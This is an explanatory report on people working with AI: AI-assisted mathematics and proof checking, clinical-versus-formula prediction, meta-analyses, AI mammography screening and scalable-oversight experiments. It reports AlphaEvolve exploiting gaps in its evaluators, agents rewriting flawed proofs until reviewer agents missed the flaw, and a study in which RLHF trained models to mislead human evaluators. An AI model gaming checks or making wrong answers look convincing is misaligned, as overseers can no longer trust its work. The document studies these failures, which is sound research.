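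It is much easier to check that players solved a problem than that machines can't. Anyone can simulate a player's path and see whether the atom arrives undisturbed, and X-ray data could confirm mimi's model of the protease. To show that machines fail, researchers have to search for a method that succeeds, and search at least as hard as the players did. Crystallographers had spent years trying other methods on the protease. The ten blind puzzles used only Rosetta, a procedure from the laboratory that helped to build the game, so they are closer to Quantum Moves in this respect, although the laboratory had good reason to make Rosetta as strong as it could.

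An open contest such as CASP better protects against comparing players with weak programs, because the groups that enter want their own programs to win and will put more effort into them than a game's designers would. Nobody outside the Quantum Moves team published a rival program until after the paper appeared.

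## Mathematicians working with AI, 2021 to 2026

Dries Sels had to write a rival algorithm to show that the Quantum Moves claim was wrong. A mathematical proof is easier to test, because other people or a program can check it step by step. When mathematicians began working with modern AI in about 2021, they framed and proved every conjecture themselves. By late 2026, AI systems were finding and writing whole proofs, and people mainly chose problems, checked that each proof answered the question they had asked, and tried to understand it.

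In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained neural networks to look for links between properties of mathematical objects. A mathematician picked two properties that might be related. If a network learned to predict one from the other better than chance, there was probably a link. The researchers then examined which parts of the input most affected the predictions. The mathematicians worked out an exact conjecture from these clues and proved it. The work led to two theorems, one about knots and one in representation theory, which studies symmetry using matrices. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *AI can partner up with human intuition to make new discoveries* credits the algorithm with the "intuition" part of the research. That is generous, since the mathematicians chose what to compare and the networks mainly helped them see which hunches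 were worth pursuing.

### AlphaEvolve and the person who writes the test

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, automates the search for examples. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, most of which asked for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. A person writes an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed object, and can add advice. A language model then writes programs that produce objects, and repeatedly rewrites the programs that score better. These programs were usually search methods that ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best object so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most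 cases and improved on it in several.

Writing the evaluator took judgement, because AlphaEvolve exploited gaps between the score and what the mathematicians wanted. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. Foldit players had exposed a fault in Rosetta's energy function in much the same way. A correct score can also give the search too little guidance. In the problem of finding how many cylinders can all touch one another, counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, and the search went better when the researchers scored distances instead.

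The division of labour varied even among closely related problems. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and the coordinates wrap round, so that a line leaving one face comes back in at the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want the smallest such set. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a pattern that uses

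p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. This slightly improved on the best construction in the literature. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and a proof, and a Google program called AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

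The mathematicians contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. As with SAM's lemma, people saw how to use the machine's output. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces, brought in ideas from probability and found a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature.

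Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and thought that human expertise and computing power together gave the best results overall. This was their impression from many runs, but they also describe a simple before-and-after test on two-dimensional Nikodym sets with q points along each side, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, and it eventually found several. If q is 10,201, these are about 94,000 and just over a million points, ignoring constants.

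The hint made a large difference, but it came from a published result, so a program that could search the literature might have found it too. On an open problem, nobody would have known it. The test is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the literature than for the value of having a person involved. The published records give a rough baseline for people working without AlphaEvolve. A baseline for the machine alone is harder to define, because AlphaEvolve cannot start until somebody has written the evaluator.

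### A workbench for mathematicians

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that lets its user intervene while it works. The user discusses a problem with a coordinating agent and approves a list of goals, which the coordinator passes to other agents that search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents must approve each report before the system marks it as finished. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator asks the user for ideas.

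Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, took a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems about groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by naming some elements and listing relations between them. For example, one element a with the relation a³ = 1 gives a group of three elements, and without that relation the group is infinite. Adding the relation a⁶ = 1 doesn't change the group, so dropping it leaves the group finite. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which dropping any one relation makes the group infinite.

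Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system tried to prove and disprove the statement in parallel. It produced a proof, but a reviewer agent found a flaw and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway and thought the strategy very clever. When he read the reviewer's criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system used his correction to write up a complete proof that the answer to the problem is yes. He then generalised the result and added examples.

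Two other users contributed mostly at the start. G. Bérczi wrote a short introduction to conjectures about the coefficients of certain expansions, including a possible approach that his earlier AlphaEvolve runs had hinted at. The system found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, and produced claimed proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when Zheng and colleagues wrote. S. Rezchikov supplied papers and discussed a technical question with the coordinator until they agreed on its exact meaning. The system then produced a lemma that essentially settled the question. He thought it also saved him a week by quickly reaching a dead end on another idea.

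These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues say that other users found the system less effective. Lackenby's case is the best evidence of joint work, because the record shows that the system supplied the strategy and Lackenby supplied the missing step. The record does not show whether the system would have filled the gap with more time, or how long Lackenby would have needed without the system.

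An agent that could not repair a flawed argument sometimes rewrote it until the reviewer agents could no longer find the flaw. Zheng and colleagues considered this fairly rare, but such arguments are also hard for people to untangle. The team also noticed that mathematicians tend to trust a well-typeset document, and language models typeset almost flawlessly.

### The 48 per cent, and what came after it

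Zheng and colleagues also report that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. For this test the developers removed the opening conversation, set the single goal of solving the problem, and required a final answer within 48 hours. Staff at Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, typed in the questions and collected the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is built on, had scored 19 per cent, but the new system had no limit on how much computing it used, so the organisation of its agents may not explain the whole gain. The result is a baseline for the system without help from a mathematician, and there is no matching score for a mathematician using it.

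FrontierMath did not stay hard for long. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor who wrote problems for the later Tier 4 recalls that AI systems solved only 2 per cent of the original problems at the launch in December 2024. People expected scores to stay below 5 per cent for years, but they reached 10 to 25 per cent within months. Epoch then added Tier 4 and suggested that AI might take decades to solve some of its problems. By October 2026 OpenAI was saying that performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, so it had expanded its tests on other problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Once AI scores are near the maximum, a person working with the AI can barely raise them.

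### What a proof assistant checks

Unlike Tier 4 problems, open problems have no known answers, so somebody has to judge the proof. Proof assistants help with this. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes the definitions, the statement and the argument in a formal language. The kernel, a small part of the program, accepts the argument only if every step follows by fixed rules. AI models can now write the long formal arguments that users of Automath had to supply themselves.

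A referee normally reads the whole argument and looks for a step that fails. If Lean has accepted the proof, she doesn't have to check the argument herself. She still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean does not check whether they express the intended question. Using Lean can save a lot of reading. An OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was too long for anyone to referee. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

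Formal statements can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. This makes "if a − b = 0 then a = b", which is true in ordinary arithmetic, false for Lean's natural numbers. Impossible conditions cause more trouble, because anything follows from them. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes.

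Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions an Erdős problem that refers to the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. An AI agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Lean could accept both results, and a mathematician would have to decide which one answers Erdős's question.

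Software can stop a solver from changing the question. Epoch's benchmark of open Erdős problems uses a checker called Comparator, which compares the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It also rejects proofs that assume anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, including those that use "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step. A person still has to check that the trusted copy states the problem correctly. Volunteers and Google staff had already written 50 of the 68 statements. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems, reviewed those 18.

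Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this belief as an appeal to authority. He says he will not know that the results are true until he has studied them himself.

### Open problems without a mathematician

Bloom chose the 68 problems for their importance and apparent difficulty, and all were open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved.

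Announcing only the successes would have hidden that difference. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who objected that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that mathematicians may have steered the search to an unknown degree. OpenAI partly answered the second objection when it announced its ten results of August 2026. It credited the model with the arguments and the Lean proofs, and said that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

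On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They covered 372 groups of results, and the company said it had posed about 4,000 problems. From these figures, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the success rate at about 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. They also found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The company described one fixed procedure for most results, with exceptions that included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the more specialised questions, which would make the human contribution even smaller.

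About 42 per cent of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. Human readers had to check the rest, and problems with the papers appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three preprints on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. The papers were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague considered a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away.

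Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the statements in the Lean proofs matched the original questions. A related mismatch had just come to light in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did solve the problem, so the theorem may still hold even though the paper gives a different argument from the one the computer checked.

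By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. On 26 October OpenAI had announced more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists mathematically. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered whether it was correct. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The Russian site 72news.ru (2026) relayed a report that researchers had verified the proof, but did not say how. It is also unclear how much of the argument was Alpöge's.

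The same article, drawing on the Financial Times, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim. The Hodge result had made his own work easier, but he was not sure that anyone understood the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the reported Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. Neither baseline in this report measures that contribution, since even a machine working "alone" has learned from centuries of human work.

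### Research without a checker

Even in mathematics, checking is slow without Lean. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems its contributors have solved but not published, asked thirty experts to grade 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Most research outside mathematics has no formal checker and no agreed definition of success.

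Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that affect a model. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

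The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one run, the agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. In the other, the agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called proof by example.

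The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had their own views on how to answer the questions, and were co-authors of the study. One experiment had similar results when repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments as they worked, and the reviewers raised many of the human experts' objections. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this showed good judgement, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

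## Expert judgement with a formula or a model

Doctors, parole boards and sales managers also have to judge without a checker. They decide each case on incomplete information, and may not find out whether they were right until months later, if at all. Psychologists began comparing such experts with simple formulas before AI existed, and the formulas generally did better. Experts who saw the formula's answer usually improved, but they would have done better still by copying it.

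### Clinicians against formulas

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where a state board considers offenders with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half of the maximum. The board could use clinical prediction, in which its members read the file, perhaps talk to the prisoner, and form an opinion. Or it could use statistical prediction, in which somebody takes a few facts, such as age and the number of earlier convictions, multiplies each by a fixed weight derived from the records of people released earlier, and adds up the results.

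The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). About 20 studies then existed, and in every one the formula did as well as the clinicians or better, although many of the formulas could have been improved. One equation did much better than psychiatric staff, even though the staff's opinions had probably influenced the later ratings of how patients had done, which gave the staff an unfair advantage. But the equation still depended on clinicians, because its inputs included vague impressions of the kind that psychiatric raters form in their daily work. The raters made useful observations, which the equation combined better than they did.

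The pattern held as studies accumulated. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface that Meehl added in 1996, which cites a review of 136 studies from many fields. No more than 5 per cent of them found the opposite.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave some reasons why formulas tend to be more accurate than clinicians. A formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, whereas a clinician's answer may change because she is tired or has a recent patient on her mind. Clinicians also seldom find out promptly whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn which facts matter.

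### Why overruling the formula usually failed

An expert may still know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Researchers still call such cases "broken legs".

Exceptions do occur, but experts identify too many. The 1989 article describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians tried to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule using the same tests was right in 83 per cent of cases.

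| | Without the rule's answer | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |

Both groups improved when they saw the rule's answer, and both would have scored 83 per cent if they had always accepted it.

As the opening section showed, a person who overrules a machine on yes-or-no questions improves its score only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrules. This gets harder as the machine gets more accurate, because fewer of its answers are wrong. Suppose a formula gets 85 of 100 cases right and a clinician overrules it in 20. If she picks those cases at random, she will correct about three errors and spoil about 17 right answers, so the score will fall to about 71.

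Clinicians had the same difficulty with an AI's advice in the four data sets where Campagner and colleagues found that the pair fell short.

### Averaging a model and a manager

Economic forecasters have had more success adjusting a model's answers. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares forecasts from the same models with and without the forecasters' adjustments. With some significant exceptions, the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not.

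In the same year, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) reported a stronger result for business forecasts in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. They combined the model's and the manager's forecasts statistically, rather than asking managers to correct the model, and the combination beat both the model alone and the manager alone in all five situations they studied. Its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast. This was a gain of 16 per cent, which implies that the better single forecast had an R² of about 0.56. They also assessed a rule of thumb that needs no statistical analysis, which is to give the two forecasts equal weight.

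Averaging helps when two forecasts miss in different directions. Suppose a shop will sell 100 coats, the model predicts 110 and the manager predicts 94. The average is 102, which is closer than either forecast. If the manager had predicted 106, the average would have been 108, and her own forecast would have been closer.

To see what happens over many forecasts, suppose the model's typical error is 10 coats and the manager's is 12, and neither is consistently too high or too low. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.) If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

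½ √(10² + 12² + 2ρ × 10 × 12)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.65 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 11.0 |

The average beats the model whenever the correlation is below 0.65, even though the manager is the worse forecaster. The exact weights matter little. At a correlation of 0.2, the best mix is 61 per cent model and 39 per cent manager, and its typical error is 8.4, compared with 8.5 for an equal mix. But if the manager were much worse, with a typical error of 20, the average would have a typical error of 11.2 even with no correlation, and the model alone would do better.

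A clinician who overrules a formula has to know which of them is right about the patient. Averaging doesn't require that, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Another likely reason is that Leli and Filskov's clinicians had the same test results as the rule, whereas a sales manager may know about a competitor's price cut that isn't in the database. Averaging also suits quantities better than yes-or-no questions, because there is no answer halfway between "brain damage" and "no brain damage", though a doctor's probability can be averaged with a program's.

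### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Results point both ways, so much depends on which studies a reviewer picks. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose main finding is in the opening section, set their selection rules in advance. They searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023. Each paper had to be in English, describe an original experiment, and report the three scores, the number of participants and enough information to work out how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

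To compare scores on different scales, they used Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If people average 60 without help and 66 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better party | Pair against the person alone |
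|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The overall loss against the better party has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so it is probably real but could be very small. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the pairs with the AI alone and found an average difference of 0.30 in the pairs' favour, though the interval just includes zero. An organisation that always used the AI would therefore not have done clearly better than one that used pairs. The pairs lost on average to whichever party was better in each experiment, but in practice somebody would have to find out which party that was.

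In a decision task, the participant chooses among set options or gives a number. In a creation task, she produces something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit a person and a computer working together because they often have both an inventive part and a routine part. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and is not statistically different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

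The biggest difference was between tasks where the AI alone did better and tasks where the person alone did better. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants used the same interface on different tasks, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice. They did not test this, but the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the result would depend on that skill.

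Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on how it had analysed a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. The AI was right 93 per cent of the time with this feedback and 87 per cent without it, while the therapists alone were right 75 per cent of the time. In another, a program classified images itself when it expected to be more reliable than the person, and left the rest to the person. Together they scored 84 per cent, against 67 for the person alone and 75 for the program alone. The work of rating AI answers can be divided the same way. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote alone.

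### Objections and newer evidence

The experiments' results varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI. Chance differences between samples would not explain nearly all of this variation (97.7 per cent for the comparison with the better party). There was also some sign of publication bias in the comparison with the person alone. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

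The losses also shrank over time. The average against the better party was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021 and 0.01 for 2022. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, though slower than the progress of AI itself.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and argued that most had given people no chance to learn. A typical participant came for one session, judged about 30 cases without any practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions that gave this feedback. The pair's average advantage over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it,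 and neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, though the 0.30 comes from just 24 comparisons. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Older evidence is less encouraging. The 1989 article describes clinicians who made 4,000 practice judgements on personality tests, with the correct diagnosis on the back of each profile, and still could not match a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. However, those clinicians were learning to read the tests, whereas Berger and colleagues are mainly concerned with learning when to trust the machine.

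A more basic objection, from Hullman, Kale and Hartline, whom Berger and colleagues cite, is that some of these experiments did not give participants enough information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer. A participant who gets the answer wrong in such an experiment has not necessarily used the AI badly.

The meta-analysis also stopped in June 2023, before most experiments with chatbots had appeared. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover the gap with a review limited to generative AI that updates itself as new papers come out. The version of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9 per cent, had a score for the AI alone, so the 0.35 depends on a small and possibly unusual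 group of experiments. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20.

The new review therefore reached much the same conclusion as the old one, from almost entirely different studies. It also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, compared with both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. This is a correlation, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis to test.

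AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model, from a different family, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions it checked about which abstracts to keep, and 83 per cent of those about which full papers to include. It also checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found none wrong. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake.

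### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening has been a large-scale test of dividing work between experts and software. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains. In Sweden, the MASAI trial used software to decide which scans needed a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to two groups, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

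Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. That is what we should expect if about 12 per cent of the scans had a second reader, because 100 scans would then need 112 readings instead of 200. Radiologists still found more cancers with AI support, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 without it, a rise of 29 per cent when calculated from the unrounded figures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

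Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI support. The researchers had designed the trial to check that AI support was no worse, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

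The trial compared radiologists using the software with pairs of radiologists working without it. No group had its scans read by the software alone, so the trial shows augmentation but not whether the radiologists improved on the software.

A Norwegian study of the software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, suggests why the rule worked. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and to 45 per cent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. A second radiologist who reads only the scans that score 10 therefore sees most of the cancers. But roughly one in eight of the cancers found at screening scored below 10, and under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would read those scans.

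Radiologists have gained less when they saw an AI's prediction and had to decide how to use it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises two such studies. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. In 2024 Yu and colleagues found that AI help made some radiologists better and others worse, in ways that were hard to predict.

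Amin and colleagues built this double counting into their model. Suppose a radiologist thinks at first that a patient is as likely to be ill as not. A shadow on the scan then makes her put the odds of illness at 4 to 1, and the program also gives 4 to 1 because of the same shadow. If the two were separate pieces of evidence, she could multiply them to get 16 to 1, but both come from one shadow, so the odds are still 4 to 1.

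MASAI's rule for assigning readers did not depend on this kind of reasoning. A scan that scored 10 got a second reader whatever the first radiologist thought of the score. But the software also advised radiologists on the scans they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that advice from that of the second reader.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. Radiologists met to discuss any scan that the AI scored above a set threshold, even if neither of the first two had picked it out. This did better than the usual double reading, but it saved no work on the first reading because two radiologists still looked at every scan.

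## Helping people check answers they could not check alone

The Swedish radiologists could all read a mammogram without software, but someone who rates an AI system's answers may have to judge a legal argument or a computer program that she could not have written. To test ways of helping her, researchers need questions whose answers they know and she does not.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. The non-experts use or train the model to do a task as reliably as they can without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the outcome. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get only good medical advice from a language model. The model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a lot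 of nonsense. If doctors confirmed that a method worked, that would be some reason to rely on it later, when a model knew more than the doctors.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration, in a simplified form, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

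| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score, a result called complementarity. They did this by cross-examining the model. On the exam questions, they asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, and tested each option as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

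The result is weaker than the table suggests. Five people did each task, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best scorer on each. Those two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, above the model's best score, so they were not non-experts in the sense the design required. Including the one who scored 84 would have raised the average unaided score on MMLU to about 63 per cent. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves. The baseline for the model alone may also be too low, because a program could use some of the participants' tricks, such as asking about each option separately, and the experiment did not test one.

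People were also overconfident. Answers given 99 per cent confidence in the four assisted participants' combined vote were right 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY.

Later experiments have had more trouble producing this kind of gain. In 2026, Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance on safety-related questions, and assisted raters were less likely than unassisted ones to be right when the model was wrong. The form of help also matters. Jain and colleagues found that raters doing fact-checking relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

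### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A rater who tends to accept confident answers with statistics in them may end up training a model to invent statistics.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described in the opening section, to train small models to answer QuALITY questions and write programs. They measured how well people could check the models' answers before and after this training. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators saw the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

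The training rewarded answers that people were predicted to approve of. One version of the QuALITY reward was based on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests to check programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the data set.

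| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became hardly any more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

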